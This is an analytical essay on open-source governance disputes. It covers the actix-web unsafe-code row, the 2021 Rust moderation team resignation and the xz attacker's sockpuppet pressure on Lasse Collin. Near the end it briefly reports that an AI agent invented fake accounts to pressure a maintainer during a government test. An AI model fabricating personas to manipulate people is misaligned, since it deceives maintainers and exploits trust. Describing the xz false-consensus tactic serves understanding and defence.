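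They still disagreed about whether the team had threatened him. A conduct team that mentions a possible ban is making a threat in Elster's sense, but a team with that power ought to warn people before using it. This ban also applied only to freedesktop.org, so Vaxry could go on developing Hyprland. Titus says the ban stopped him from reporting problems or submitting patches on freedesktop.org.

The publicity may have hurt Hyprland as well. When Jarkko Sakkinen asked on social media whether Fedora, a widely used version of Linux, would move to Hyprland, one commenter doubted that any such system would feature it prominently and linked to DeVault's post as the reason. This is only one person's guess, but Ehmke expected outsiders to make the same kind of judgement about Opal.

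## Actix-web, 2020: accurate criticism, a crowd and a maintainer who left

Critics of actix-web, a popular framework for building web services in Rust, said that some of its code could corrupt a computer's memory. They were right, and anyone could test the claim by running a program, unlike Ehmke's forecast that Opal would lose contributors. The argument spread to Reddit in three separate rounds. Unlike Hector Martin, actix-web's founder Nikolay Kim was the crowd's target, and he quit after the third round, in January 2020.

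### Unsafe code

Rust's compiler enforces memory rules, including one that no part of a program may refer to a piece of data while another part can change it. Without this rule, one function could hold a reference to the first item of a list while another function adds an item. If the list has outgrown its space, the program copies it somewhere larger and frees the old memory. If the first function then uses its reference, it accesses memory that the program may be using for something else, a mistake called a use-after-free.

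The compiler can't check everything, so a programmer can mark a block of code as `unsafe` and take responsibility for checking it. In *A sad day for Rust* (17 January 2020), Steve Klabnik explained that even printing to the screen requires unsafe code, so every useful Rust program relies on somebody's unsafe code. Other programmers can safely call that code if its author checked it properly. If they can break the memory rules without writing `unsafe` themselves, the code is unsound. Klabnik, who had worked on Rust for years, thought the whole community was anxious that everyone's programs might depend on an unsound library.

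Actix-web did extremely well in speed comparisons, but it also contained a lot of unsafe code, much of it unnecessary according to Klabnik. This led to the first row in 2018. GitLab's *Multiple memory safety issues in actix-web* (2021) lists flaws from that period, including code that turned read-only references into ones that could change the data. Kim eventually accepted changes that removed much of the unsafe code. In 2019 he refused another fix, and a second uproar followed. Lovy reported in *The Trials and Tribulations of actix-web and the OSS community* that Kim then merged the fix and acknowledged an "understanding gap" about what `unsafe` means.

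### The bug report

The third round concerned actix-service, a smaller library that actix-web was built on. It had its own container type, called Cell, with a method that gave callers a reference they could use to change the contents. The method never checked whether another such reference already existed. Sergey Davidoff, posting as Shnatsel, reported this with a three-line example that put a list in a Cell and called the method twice. After the second call the program's behaviour was undefined, which means Rust guarantees nothing about what the program will do.

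Kim replied that this was internal code and that nothing in it called the method repeatedly. He added, "Please, don't start," and closed the report. Davidoff answered that the two references could come from different functions, as long as they existed at the same time. Kim asked for a test that showed the problem.

The developer Nemo157, with help from repnop, soon wrote a short program that used only the library's safe public functions. They ran it under Miri, a tool that executes Rust code and reports undefined behaviour, and it found some. This refuted Kim's defence that outsiders could not reach the internal code.

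Yuki Okushi (JohnTitor), who helped Kim maintain the project, reopened the report. Kim wrote "nice! finally some real code!" and quickly attempted a fix, but Nemo157 found a way around it. Nemo157 then offered a patch that passed every existing test and made the program stop with an error when it asked for a second reference. Nemo157 noted that someone still had to measure the patch's effect on the library's speed. Kim replied only "this patch is boring".

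The complaint was valid. RustSec's *bespoke Cell implementation allows obtaining several mutable references to the same data* (2020), an entry in a database of flaws in Rust libraries, confirms that the code could corrupt memory. RustSec rated the flaw medium severity, at 5.5 out of 10, assuming that an attacker would need local access and could crash a program but not read its data. Users had good reason to want a fix, but the flaw was not an emergency.

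Kim and his critics also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Kim wanted evidence of harm before changing anything, which is a normal request in a bug report, and he was pleased when the evidence came. The LWN commenter khim (2024) objected, in *Herb Sutter on increasing safety in C++*, that Kim expected people to justify removing unsafe code but not adding it. This objection fits Rust's convention that whoever writes `unsafe` is claiming to have checked the code. Undefined behaviour may also do no visible damage until somebody changes the compiler or the surrounding program, so a library can pass its tests and still be unsound.

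### What Reddit added

On 16 January Davidoff published an article testing several Rust programs that fetch web pages and commenting on the amount of unsafe code in each. The passage on actix-service, which Klabnik quotes, described the flaw correctly and named no individual, so it was hardly a callout post. But Davidoff also wrote that the maintainers "have refused to investigate" the flaw. That matches Kim's first replies but not the later part of the thread, where Okushi had reopened the report and Kim was trying to repair the code. The surviving copy of the thread has no timestamps, so the sentence may have been true when Davidoff wrote it. Readers who went straight from the article to Reddit could not have known about the reopened report or the attempted repair.

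Klabnik described the reaction on Reddit as "extra nasty" and said some people went far over the line. He wrote from memory and quoted none of them, so it is hard to judge how bad the worst comments were. The bug thread contains milder hostility. When Kim called the patch boring, the user CJKay replied, "So is resolving silent data corruption." Another user, bbqsrc, told Kim "Please just stop writing Rust" and accused him of not respecting soundness or the rules for numbering versions. Okushi replied to bbqsrc that he understood the point but that it did not excuse offensive words.

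Kim deleted the bug report and moved the project from its public address to his personal account. DevClass' *Rust framework dev says ‘I’m done with Open Source’…has second thoughts* quotes much of his farewell note. He wrote that he had used unsafe code because he believed it was safe, and was "very happy that someone found real problem". He apologised for deleting the report, which he called a stupid idea. He had been angry about the "last two personal comments", probably those from CJKay and bbqsrc, which arrived while he was thinking about how to solve the problem.

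A handful of people in the bug thread made the technical progress. Some of them may have found the thread through Reddit, so the crowd could have helped a little. Otherwise the crowd mostly added repetition and abuse, and it arrived after Kim had conceded that the flaw was real.

The crowd had some reason to think publicity was necessary. ms-tg (2024), in *Herb Sutter on increasing safety in C++*, listed three fixes from 2019 that Kim had at first rejected or had merged and then reverted. Kim had given way after an uproar in both earlier rounds. But the uproar came with good arguments and working patches, so nobody can tell which changed his mind.

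Even if the pressure worked, it did harm that the people applying it couldn't see at the time. Kim said in his note that he had spent less time with the community after each row. A maintainer who has withdrawn like that is likely to answer the next report more curtly, and outsiders will take this as proof that he only responds to pressure. Klabnik asked how responsive anyone would be after the way people had treated Kim the last time.

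### How fair comments become a pile-on

The Rust forum on Reddit had about 87,000 subscribers. Suppose that one in 500 of them wrote a single comment about Kim, and that 95 per cent of those comments were polite and accurate. He would have 174 comments to read, about nine of them abusive. Each polite commenter would have spent two minutes making one reasonable point, but Kim would spend an evening reading 165 comments that all told him he was careless. That would be a pile-on even if moderators deleted the nine abusive comments.

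The hundredth comment saying that the code is unsound adds no information to the first, but it makes it more unpleasant to keep disagreeing, and would do so even if the code were perfect. By the test for leverage, the comments together are therefore pressure, although each is an ordinary argument on its own. No commenter has to intend this. Most wouldn't notice it, because each sees themselves as adding one opinion to a public discussion, and for many it was presumably their first such discussion, while it was Kim's third.

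This helps with a disagreement that was still going on at LWN four years later. A commenter called Khim linked to one of the critical articles and asked whether it looked like bullying. Another commenter quoted Kim's note and called it authoritative on how he had felt. Khim could be right that the article was fair, and Kim could still have felt bullied. Rob Ede, who later took over much of the work on actix-web, told Rust Magazine that it must have seemed to Kim like "brigading or even bullying". Ede still thought the critics had been at least partly right about the code.

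Users did need a warning, and one advisory can warn many people. RustSec's entry describes the flaw, gives the version that fixed it and doesn't mention Kim's character. RustSec already had an entry about actix-web from 2018, so this way of warning users existed before the third round. An advisory would have been less satisfying than an argument on Reddit and wouldn't have forced Kim to accept the patch, but it would have let users decide for themselves whether to keep the library.

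### The handover

*That About Wraps It Up For Actix-Web*, Lovy's second post on the affair, called the soundness complaint legitimate and the abuse a reason to quit, and concluded that "now everyone loses". Ede, one of the users who lost out, had submitted his first change to actix-web, a feature his employer needed, the day before the project vanished. He looked on Reddit for people to help him fork it, and they got as far as a chat server and a possible name, Actica.

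They didn't need the fork, because within days Kim restored the project and made Okushi its leader. Kim wrote that a lot of people depended on actix and that it would be unfair to delete it. Okushi had little time, so from February to May 2020 Ede went through the code, removing many of the unsafe blocks and leaving a comment on each one that remained. In September the new team released version 3.0, which Actix announced as the "safest, most stable version yet".

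The publicity does seem to have contributed to the repair, since Ede says he did the audit partly to prevent more such rows. But Okushi had reopened the bug report while Kim was still in charge, and Kim was working on a fix. Kim's departure may even have delayed it. Ede recalled that patches for the flaw were already in place when he started, but Davidoff (2020), in *Remove unsound custom Cell*, did not remove the faulty type until 19 July, about six months after reporting it. He replaced it with the standard Rust type he had recommended in the original thread.

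The recovery also depended on luck. Ede says he took on the work partly because he had a lot of free time that year, and a project whose only maintainer quits can't count on finding someone like him. Kim had written that the damage to actix-web's reputation was done and that he didn't think it could recover. He was too pessimistic, since the project was still active years later, but he believed it when he left. This suggests that talk of a ruined reputation can drive a maintainer away even when it is wrong.

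### How typical this is

Researchers have mostly studied comments and threads on GitHub, so their work provides little evidence about crowds that form on Reddit. They often use the word toxicity for behaviour likely to make someone leave. In an early study of 100 GitHub issue comments, published in 2022, Miller and colleagues found that the most common forms were entitlement, arrogance, insults and trolling, and that they came from both newcomers and experienced contributors. The sample was selected from known cases of trouble, so it can be used to describe toxicity but not to estimate how often it occurs.

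Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2025), in *The Landscape of Toxicity*, used a much larger sample. They picked projects at random within three levels of activity and added a group of gaming projects, for a total of 2,828 projects with about 16 million pull requests and 101.5 million comments. They collected the data between October 2022 and January 2023 and left out bot accounts. ToxiCR, an automatic toxicity detector, classified every comment, and the researchers read 600 themselves to check it.

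Profanity was the most frequent form of toxicity, followed by trolling and insults. Gaming projects were seven times as toxic as others. Toxicity was also higher in popular projects, and lower in projects that had corporate sponsors or resolved a larger share of their issues. People who had written toxic comments before were more likely to write them again and to receive them.

These are associations, and for several of them causation could run in either direction. Quick repairs may keep users calm, or abuse may drive away the people who would make them. A company that pays maintainers might also speed up repairs and hire someone to moderate. In Kim's case the influence seems to have gone both ways, since his short answers angered people and their anger made him withdraw.

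Imran and Sarker (2025), in *Silent Is Not Actually Silent*, looked more closely at bug reports, the kind of thread where Kim's critics argued with him. From 8,723 bug threads from 2024 in 100 projects, they chose 203 with the help of two detectors, read them together and judged 81 toxic. Just over half of the toxic comments they examined came from the person who reported the bug. In 17 threads, the toxicity began because a user thought the bug was serious and the maintainers apparently didn't, much as in the actix-web thread.

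Further toxic comments followed in 24 of the 81 threads, or about 30 per cent. Maintainers resolved the bug in six of those 24 threads, compared with 30 of the other 57. This doesn't prove that the later insults stopped the repairs, because people also have more time and more reason to insult each other when nobody is fixing a bug.

Imran and Sarker also found that 23 of 79 toxic bug reports (29 per cent) had a link to a pull request, which suggests that somebody had at least worked on a fix. Two earlier studies had found 40 and 36 per cent, and Imran and Sarker took their lower rate as a sign that toxicity makes fixes less likely. The comparison is weak because the earlier studies used different projects and years. With 79 threads, chance alone could also move the figure by about ten percentage points either way, enough to explain the smaller gap. The 122 threads that Imran and Sarker had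 read and found harmless would have made a better comparison group.

Maintainers enforced a code of conduct in only three of the 81 threads, even though the researchers had chosen projects that showed signs of active moderation. This doesn't necessarily mean the maintainers were neglectful. One of the comments labelled unprofessional began "Darn it, now I can't reproduce", which few people would want a maintainer to punish, and any private warnings wouldn't appear in the threads.

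Ede, a maintainer on the new actix-web team, told Rust Magazine that the team had moved initial requests for help from GitHub to a chat server, where other users answer many of them. The team also deals with spam, quarrels and breaches of the code of conduct, and had kept these under control "so far". Ede found it harder to refuse regular contributors, because he wanted them to stay motivated. He tries to understand their reasons, and then sometimes reworks a pull request heavily or closes it. Chat lets frustrated users talk to other users before they reach a tired maintainer, but it offers no obvious remedy for what happened to Kim, who could not moderate the crowd on Reddit.

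### Refusals without reasons

The maintainer rejected Nemo157's patch with the comment "This patch is boring", which didn't explain what a better patch would look like. Such refusals seem to be common. In one 2026 sample, 67.9 per cent of rejected pull requests had no clear reason for the rejection.

Silence plausibly invites people to widen a dispute. A contributor who hears that a change is too slow can measure it, make it faster and try again. One who hears nothing can only ask again or take the question to someone else, and onlookers will guess at a motive, such as laziness or arrogance. Kim might have had a decent objection to the patch, since actix-web was known for its speed and nobody had yet measured how fast the patch was. If he had asked for a benchmark, CJKay would have had no reason to be sarcastic.

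However, the percentage doesn't show that silence causes escalation. If most refusals come without a reason and few of them lead to a public dispute, most people evidently put up with not getting one. Giving a reason doesn't always prevent a dispute either, as Shambaugh found at matplotlib. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare how often explained and unexplained refusals lead to wider disputes. Even that comparison could be misleading, because maintainers may be more likely to explain the refusals they expect people to dispute.

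Giving reasons also takes time, and a maintainer may owe them to many strangers. In *How to maintain an Open Source project*, jyn suggests telling people why an issue is being closed and, if it isn't too much effort, what might change the decision. This takes fairly little time, since one sentence would often be enough. A contributor who disagrees can then dispute the reason rather than the maintainer's character, though some will attack the character anyway.

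### What a toxicity detector measures

Projects might try to automate early detection of this sort of trouble. ToxiCR, the detector used in both of the 2025 studies, was trained on 19,651 hand-labelled code review comments. It scores each new comment, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as toxic. Imran and Sarker also used the language model Llama 3.1 to rate whole threads from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.7.

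ToxiCR flagged 861 of the 8,723 threads and Llama flagged 789, but both flagged only 148 of the same threads. If each tool had picked that many threads at random, they would have shared about 78. Imran and Sarker read those 148 and another 55 that one tool had scored at 0.99 or higher. Their totals imply the following results.

| Flagged by | Threads read | Judged toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Both tools | 148 | 58 |
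| ToxiCR only, at 0.99 or higher | 38 | 22 |
| Llama only, at 0.99 or higher | 17 | 1 |

Even when both tools flagged a thread, human readers agreed only 39 per cent of the time. ToxiCR had done much better on its own code review data. Bug reports are harder to classify, partly because they contain stack traces, the lists of function and file names that a program prints when it crashes. The file ending ".ass" and the term "nerd-font" caused false alarms.

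The problem is worse because toxic threads are rare. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless comment in a hundred, a thread of ten comments, roughly the average length here, has almost a 10 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. If only one or two threads in a hundred are toxic, most of the alarms will be false.

This kind of detector scores wording, but a threat depends on what the speaker can do and whether the listener knows it. The threat "It would be a pity if your users had to hear about this from me" contains no rude words. The only threat in the 81 toxic threads came from a project insider who told someone to "enjoy the ban and learn some manners", which is easy to recognise because it is also an insult. The sample probably missed politer threats. A rudeness filter might also pass the callout post about Shambaugh, which put its accusations in terms of fairness and prejudice.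 It would pass all 165 polite comments in the Reddit example, because the harm there comes from their number.

Rude objections, by contrast, can contain valid criticism. Imran and Sarker labelled "This isn't Windows compatible at all, are you joking?" as mocking, and a complaint that a function was "very weird and messed up" as arrogant. The first may well be a correct report that the software doesn't run on Windows, and the second came with a request to fix the function as the writer had suggested. Bbqsrc's comment to Kim is a harder case because it was a personal attack that also referred to a real flaw. A moderator can accept the criticism while objecting to the wording, as Okushi did, but a filter that hides the comment also hides the criticism.

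Automatically hiding all 203 threads would have silenced 122 harmless discussions along with the 81 toxic ones. Someone whose crash report is hidden because of a file name has wasted the time spent writing it, and other users may never hear about the bug. People who write bluntly in a second language may be more likely to have their posts hidden by mistake. Unless the software displays a reason, the person silenced has also received another unexplained refusal, and can now fairly complain about censorship on Reddit. A project can avoid much of this by having the detector alert a moderator instead of hiding threads, but then a volunteer has to read all the false alarms.

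## Rust, 2021: moderators resign in public over an unaccountable core team

On 22 November 2021, Andrew Gallant announced in a public pull request that he, Andre Bogus and Matthieu M. were resigning from Rust's moderation team "in protest of the Core Team placing themselves unaccountable to anyone but themselves". The three were the whole of the team, which enforced Rust's code of conduct, and the Core Team was the project's governing body. Unlike Nikolay Kim, who left actix-web, a project written in Rust, under pressure from strangers, the moderators were insiders protesting against their own project's leadership.

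### Nobody above the core team

According to *Rust core team alumni* (2022), the core team's early members, all employees of Mozilla Research, "became the core team by fiat", and Rust made its governance structure official only in February 2015, in RFC 1068 (a request for comments, Rust's formal kind of proposal). *Governance*, a page adapted from that RFC, describes the core team as the leadership of the whole project. Other teams made the decisions in their own areas, such as the compiler and the standard library.

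When the moderators wanted to act against a member of one of these teams, they reviewed the case with the core team. Levick and Bos (2021) explained in *Follow-up on the moderation issue* that this process went wrong when the core team was itself an interested party. Its members would be judging a case in which they had a stake, but if they stayed out, the moderators would be acting alone against the project's leaders, with no rule for how to do it. *The First Rust Governance Crisis?* (2021), a commentary from outside the project, adds that the core team selected the moderators. Rust's moderators had no equivalent of Linus Torvalds, whom Danilo Krummrich could ask to settle the Linux dispute.

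The two teams argued about the case for eight months. Levick and Bos were writing for Rust's leadership, including the core team, so their account isn't neutral, but they credit both sides with substantial effort. They say misunderstandings gradually became distrust, until nobody could have the full context. The moderators said much less about what they had tried. In their notice, they said they had been unable to enforce the code of conduct properly, and Matthieu M. wrote on Reddit that relations with the core team had been getting worse for months.

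### What the notice asked for

*Rust Mod Team Resigns in Protest of 'Unaccountable' Core Team*, Nguyen's repost of a report by The New Stack, sets out the moderators' recommendations. They wanted the Rust community to agree on a process for overseeing the core team, and team members outside the core team to choose the next moderators. They recommended that the new moderators take advice from team members on how to discover and handle unhealthy conflict, perhaps with professional mediators. They also wanted the new moderators to keep their team large and diverse enough, which the outgoing three admitted they had failed to do.

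Unlike Ehmke at Opal, the moderators didn't ask for anyone's removal. They asked for a process for overseeing the core team, which could just as well have cleared its members as found against them. Readers could judge whether Rust needed one without knowing anything about the case.

The notice left out what had happened and who was involved. The moderators wrote that they had "avoided airing specific grievances beyond unaccountability" to protect confidentiality, and offered to talk to team members who wanted advice or clarity. They also urged "extreme skepticism" of any statement in which the core team claimed to explain the situation.

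### An accusation without details

Outsiders could easily check some of this. Adam Jacob, a co-founder of the software company Chef, had no inside information, but he could see that nobody had a way to remove a core team member, and he called the arrangement an "oligarchy". Outsiders had no evidence to tell them whether the core team had deliberately escaped oversight. The moderators' phrase "placing themselves unaccountable" suggests that it had, whereas Levick and Bos describe a gap in the rules that neither team managed to get around.

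Some people guessed at the reasons for the resignation. The New Stack's report mentioned an earlier quarrel about Amazon's influence on Rust, then added an update saying that the two were unrelated. Commenters on Slashdot's *Rust's Moderation Team Resigns to Protest 'Unaccountable' Core Team* passed on rumours about individuals. Matthieu M. apologised on Reddit to three people who had just joined the core team and assured them that the resignation was not a judgement on their appointment. They were three of the nine core team members who signed a joint reply that week. The moderators could have excluded these three in their notice without revealing anything about the case, though this would have narrowed suspicion to the others.

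People with the right contacts could learn more about the disputes than most of Rust's users, who had only the public statements. In *Rust*, the blogger fasterthanlime recalled belonging to two private discussion groups where Rust people gathered, and using them to find out how serious each dispute was.

The core team could hardly defend itself. Bos wrote that she couldn't say more without violating the privacy of those involved, including the people who had reported the problem. The moderators' call for extreme scepticism made this worse, because readers had already been told not to believe a core team member who might truthfully say "I had no part in this". The New Stack, as quoted in Slashdot's *Rust Project Reveals New 'Constitution' in Wake of Crisis*, reported that the moderators later withdrew the suggestion that people shouldn't trust the core team, and apologised for it.

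Khionu Sybiern and Josh Gould took over as moderators and closed the case in May 2022. In *Concluding the events of last November*, Sybiern (2022) wrote that it was "not a simple case of a CoC violation" but a long-standing problem of collaboration and communication that involved personal conflict and burnout. Everybody concerned remained in good standing. Outsiders had to take this account on trust too, though it came from people who had not been part of the original quarrel. The account weakens any suspicion that the core team was hiding an obvious offence. It does not resolve the complaint about structure, because a project may lack a fair way to determine fault even when nobody turns out to be clearly at fault.

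### Whether the moderators had to go public

The moderators had a good case for going public. They had spent eight months on a dispute that no one had the authority to settle, and they asked for a remedy that other people in the project could provide. They also gave up their own positions, combining exit with voice. Because the project lists its teams publicly, people would have noticed three moderators leaving even without an announcement.

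The resignation was still leverage, since it would have embarrassed the core team just as much if the team had been right about the case. But the rest of the project needed to know that nobody could reliably apply the code of conduct to its leaders, and the resignation made that public.

The moderators may still have had people to ask inside the project. The leads of the other teams had no formal power over the core team, but they had enough standing to help take charge within days of the resignation. Bos, one of those leads, called the resignation "unexpected", which suggests the moderators hadn't told the leads it was coming. The moderators could have asked the leads for an oversight process without disclosing confidential details, or emailed the whole project, as Bos did in December.

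That email went to about 300 people, and Bos thought that opening a discussion to all of them effectively made it public. So a message to everyone would probably have leaked, though it might have been calmer. Going to the leads first looks like the better option, but after eight months of failing to agree with one group of leaders, the moderators might reasonably have doubted that a second group would do more. They were justified in making the structural complaint public, but had much less excuse for telling strangers in advance to distrust the other side.

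### Replacing the core team

The core team first replied three days after the notice, in a joint statement titled *In response to the moderation team resignation* (Hobson Sayers, Williams and colleagues, 2021). The 23 signers said that they were working on next steps and were committed to the project's long-term health, but they neither accepted nor denied the accusation. They included team leads, the two new moderators, and representatives on the board of the Rust Foundation, a separate body that mainly handles money.

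Bos's email of 10 December was more useful. It promised written procedures for complex moderation cases, a resolution of the case behind the dispute, and a new governance structure. By the following April, Levick and Bos had formally interviewed more than 20 project leaders and listed 11 ways a new structure could fail (*Governance Update*, 2022). Two closely match the moderators' complaint. Leaders might hold themselves to different standards, for instance by reinterpreting a vague policy while applying it, and vague policies are easy to abuse even without bad intentions. Others, such as overworked leaders and too little money for administration, had little to do with the resignation.

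Seven people, including core team members and both new moderators, then wrote the reform and published a full draft around the start of March 2023. Losare-Lusby, Triplett and colleagues explained that every member of the interim leadership had to approve it, so core team members would be voting to abolish their own team. The Leadership Council replaced both the core team and the interim group on 20 June, as the Rust Project announced in *Introducing the Rust Leadership Council* (2023). Each of nine top-level teams chose one representative. Moderation has a seat, according to a June 2026 copy of the membership list in the Rust Project's *Leadership council*.

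### How the council and the moderators check each other

The Rust Project's *Moderation, disagreements, and conflicts* allows the moderators to discipline council members, just as they can discipline anyone else in the project. For example, if a contributor reports the compiler team's representative for repeated insults and the moderators decide to remove that person from the council, the council can't overrule them. The compiler team sends a new representative, and the moderators' decision automatically triggers an audit.

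The auditors are "contingent moderators", at least three trusted people whom both bodies have approved and who belong to neither. They check whether the moderators followed their own written procedures and report the result without revealing private information. This addresses part of the problem outsiders had in 2021, because someone other than the accuser and the accused can now see the evidence, though the public still can't.

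The auditors can't reverse a bad decision if the moderators followed every procedure. They also can't see private information that someone gave the moderators before the auditors' names were on the public list. This protects people who report a problem, since they can check the list first and object to anyone with a conflict of interest. But an auditor who joins halfway through an eight-month case can't see private information from the first four months.

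If the council and the moderators deadlock, either body can dissolve both by a unanimous vote, though the moderators can do so only if there are at least three of them. The top-level teams then choose new representatives, and the contingent moderators temporarily take over moderation. Nobody removed this way can serve on either body for at least a year.

In 2021 the moderators could give up only their own positions, and the core team stayed in place. Under the new rule, they could have forced the core team out with them. In Elster's terms, this gives each side a threat, but carrying it out would hurt both sides equally, which discourages either from using it over a minor quarrel. Either side can also make the threat in private. Under the rules, dissolution is an absolute last resort, and any hint of it is a signal to negotiate.

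The moderation team of NixOS, a version of Linux, also resigned together in September 2025 because the project's steering committee had repeatedly overridden it, according to LWN's *NixOS moderation team resigns*. A commenter under *A statement from members of the moderation team* held up Rust's dissolution rule as a model. The ban on overruling moderators is probably more relevant, since it would have applied from the first time the committee stepped in.

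### How much the resignation caused

The people who carried out the reform linked it to the resignation. Sybiern called the resignation a "catalyst", and Levick (2022), in *Governance Update*, wrote that the drafters were paying "explicit attention" to the issues behind it. Josh Triplett, one of the drafters, told The New Stack that the crisis had produced widespread agreement that Rust needed a better formal structure.

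Bos wrote in the email that everyone in the leadership, including the whole core team, already knew that Rust had to change how it governed itself. Leaders who had just lost their moderators had some reason to say so, but the claim is believable because the project had outgrown an informal document from 2015. The resignation probably determined when the work began and how detailed the checks between moderators and leaders became. Rust might well have replaced the core team eventually without it, given the problems with overwork and administration.

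Several core team members also left in the months after the moderators resigned, but this is poor evidence that the resignation forced them out. The Rust Project's *Changes in the Core Team* (2022) announced three departures in January, including Steve Klabnik's, and said he would now use Rust instead of making it. In July, another *Changes in the Core Team* (2022) announced two more, and said that one of those leaving, Aidan Hobson Sayers, wanted to spend more time on Rust at his own company. The dispute may still have played a part, since people often give polite reasons for leaving.

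### The RustConf keynote, 2023

The reform took almost 19 months, and another public row broke out before it was finished. The organisers of RustConf, the language's main conference, had invited JeanHeyd Meneide to give a keynote on compile-time programming. About two weeks later they called to say the keynote would become an ordinary talk because of a decision within Rust's leadership. Meneide withdrew on 26 May 2023 and described the call in *i am no longer speaking at rustconf 2023* (2023).

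The leadership apologised within three days. In the Rust Project's *On the RustConf keynote* (2023), the interim group admitted that the decision was wrong and blamed its own lack of clear rules, which had left members unsure whether a statement was a group decision or one person's view. It promised to require strict consensus and to speed up work on the new council. Several people who had shown poor judgement, whom the group didn't name, gave up their top-level roles.

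In 2021 the project had waited 18 days for a proper explanation. One reason for the difference is that Meneide was free to tell the whole story because it was Meneide's own, while the moderators' case involved other people's confidential reports. The leadership could also confirm Meneide's account without exposing anyone who had complained in private.

A commenter in *Why is there so much mismanagement in the Rust foundation and core*, a thread on Rust's user forum, considered the two disputes very different, because the first was mostly about a lack of oversight. But both arose partly because Rust's leaders lacked clear rules for making decisions together. In April 2022 Levick and Bos wrote that the interim group's chat let leaders reach consensus "quickly and confidently", and in the same email they warned against vague procedures. A year later, despite having brought more leaders into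 the conversation, the group still had no clear way of telling when it had reached a decision.

The keynote dispute shows that the moderators' resignation had still not fixed Rust's leadership after 18 months. It can't show whether the Leadership Council works, because the council was not created until three and a half weeks later. *Lessons from Rust*, an analysis on the NixOS forum, says that Rust needed "a second crisis" before it had a governance proposal. If that means the keynote dispute, the order is wrong. The draft proposal had been public for nearly three months and teams were already choosing representatives when the dispute began, so it could at most have sped up the last step in setting up the council.

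The new checks might not have saved Meneide's keynote either. Moderators could now remove a representative who treated a speaker badly, but only afterwards. The more relevant change is that the Rust Project's *Leadership Council* sets out which decisions the council may make itself and which it leaves to the teams, so someone in Meneide's position could at least find out who was meant to decide.

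## Invented supporters: the xz mailing list and an AI agent's fake accounts

The moderators who resigned from Rust were well known inside the project, but the people who complained to Lasse Collin in 2022 were strangers to him, and some were probably invented. Collin was the unpaid maintainer of xz, a file-compression library widely used on Linux systems. He had designed its file format, with some help, between 2005 and 2008. Four years after the complaints to Collin, an AI agent invented people to pressure another maintainer during a British government test.

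### The messages to Collin

A contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending small, harmless patches to xz's mailing list in October 2021. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, Tan sent another patch on 19 April 2022. Three days later, someone using the name Jigar Kumar complained that xz's maintainer, Lasse Collin, hadn't merged it, writing, "Patches spend years on this mailing list." Collin had already merged four of Tan's patches by then.

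On 19 May someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow. He said that he had too little time, that something would have to change in the long term, and that Tan, who had been helping him privately, might get a bigger role.

Kumar then became more hostile. On 7 June, in a message Collin could read, Kumar told Ens to expect no progress "until there is new maintainer" and said that the current maintainer had lost interest. Collin replied the next day that he hadn't lost interest, but that his "ability to care" had been limited, mostly because of long-term mental health problems. He added that xz was an unpaid hobby project. Six days later Kumar told him, "Right now you choke your repo," and asked why he was delaying a change of maintainer.

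Ens was gentler on 21 June, expressing sympathy about Collin's health and advising him to know his limits. But Ens added that "the community desires more" and suggested that Collin hand over either the Java version or the main C version. The next day Kumar publicly asked Tan why Tan couldn't merge the patch without Collin.

On 29 June Collin wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already" and that a change was in progress. Tan had merge rights by the end of the year and published a first release in March 2023. In February 2024 Tan hid a back door in xz that would have let an attacker take control of other people's computers. A developer discovered it the following month.

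### Why the complaints looked ordinary

Cox's timeline lists seven messages from Kumar and Ens over two months, which is few for a widely used library. Mensching (2024), in *a microcosm of the interactions in open source projects*, quoted the exchange a day after the back door became public, as an example of how users commonly treat maintainers. He was still unsure whether to call Kumar an accomplice. O'Reilly's *Attacking Supply Chains at the Source* likewise describes the attack as bullying of a kind "all too common" in open source. Real users' rudeness helped the attacker go unnoticed, because it gave Collin little reason to find a rude email suspicious.

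The complaints were also partly true. Collin agreed that he was short of time. Some patches for the Java version that a contributor first sent in early 2021 were still under review three years later. Kumar's remark about patches waiting for years was therefore fair to the project as a whole, although Tan's patch was only three days old. Someone who wished Collin well might also have told him to share the work.

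Most of the suspicious facts emerged after the back door was discovered. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses had never appeared anywhere else online, even in data stolen from other sites, or again on the xz list. Kumar and Ens had also both pressed Collin to give up control, which benefited Tan. In March 2024, messages from more unknown addresses supported a request that Debian, a version of Linux, adopt the new xz release. Cox thinks the 2022 accounts were probably fake.

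The missing history is weaker evidence than it first seems, at least for Ens. Plenty of sincere people write to a mailing list once or twice from a new address. Ens also wrote to Collin again on 5 March 2024, asking when the next Java release would come out and why the Java version was so much slower than the C one. Those are normal questions from a user. Ens may have been a real person whose impatience happened to help Tan, or the attacker may have kept using the account to make it look real. The messages to Debian are better evidence because they repeated the pattern when Tan had something to gain from it. In June 2022, though, Collin could see only two strangers who agreed with each other.

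Cox's claim that the pressure "worked" is stronger than the dates support. Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Tan on 19 May, when the timeline shows only one complaint from Kumar and one question from Ens. He also wrote that he had been thinking for "a long time" about finding a co-maintainer, and Tan's months of competent work were a good reason for the choice. The later messages probably made Collin hurry, and they made it harder for him to keep going slowly while he looked for someone else. Hackaday's *exploit the stressed out package maintainer exploit the software package* (2024) describes the method as applying pressure from several sources while only the attacker offers to help.

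### What a second account adds

People reasonably give more weight to a complaint when a second person makes it independently. Suppose a maintainer thinks it equally likely that most users are content and that most are fed up, and that a stranger who writes in is three times as likely to complain if most are fed up than if most are content. One complaint should raise his estimate that most are fed up from 50 to 75 per cent, and a second, independent complaint should raise it to 90. If one sincere user wrote both messages, his estimate should stay at 75. If the writer would have complained regardless of how users felt, it should stay at 50. If he believes two people wrote to him, he will reach 90 in all three cases.

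This is false consensus, in which people appear to have reached the same view independently, but one person, or a few working together, wrote all the messages. The repeated criticism of actix-web on Reddit put pressure on Nikolay Kim, but he could also learn from it how many users were annoyed. Invented users can put the same pressure on a maintainer without providing any information about real ones. Ens's claim about what "the community" wanted was a reputation appeal, and it would have put just as much pressure on Collin if every real user of xz had been satisfied.

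People brought into a dispute can turn against the person who brought them in, as Linus Torvalds did with Hector Martin. Fake accounts also remove this risk, because whoever creates them controls what they say.

Invented supporters can also keep the contributor who benefits out of the argument. Cox's timeline contains no complaint from Tan. If Kumar's messages had come under Tan's name, Collin would have learned something about the person he was about to trust. Because they came under another name, Collin could be annoyed with Kumar and still be grateful to Tan.

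### The foundations' warning

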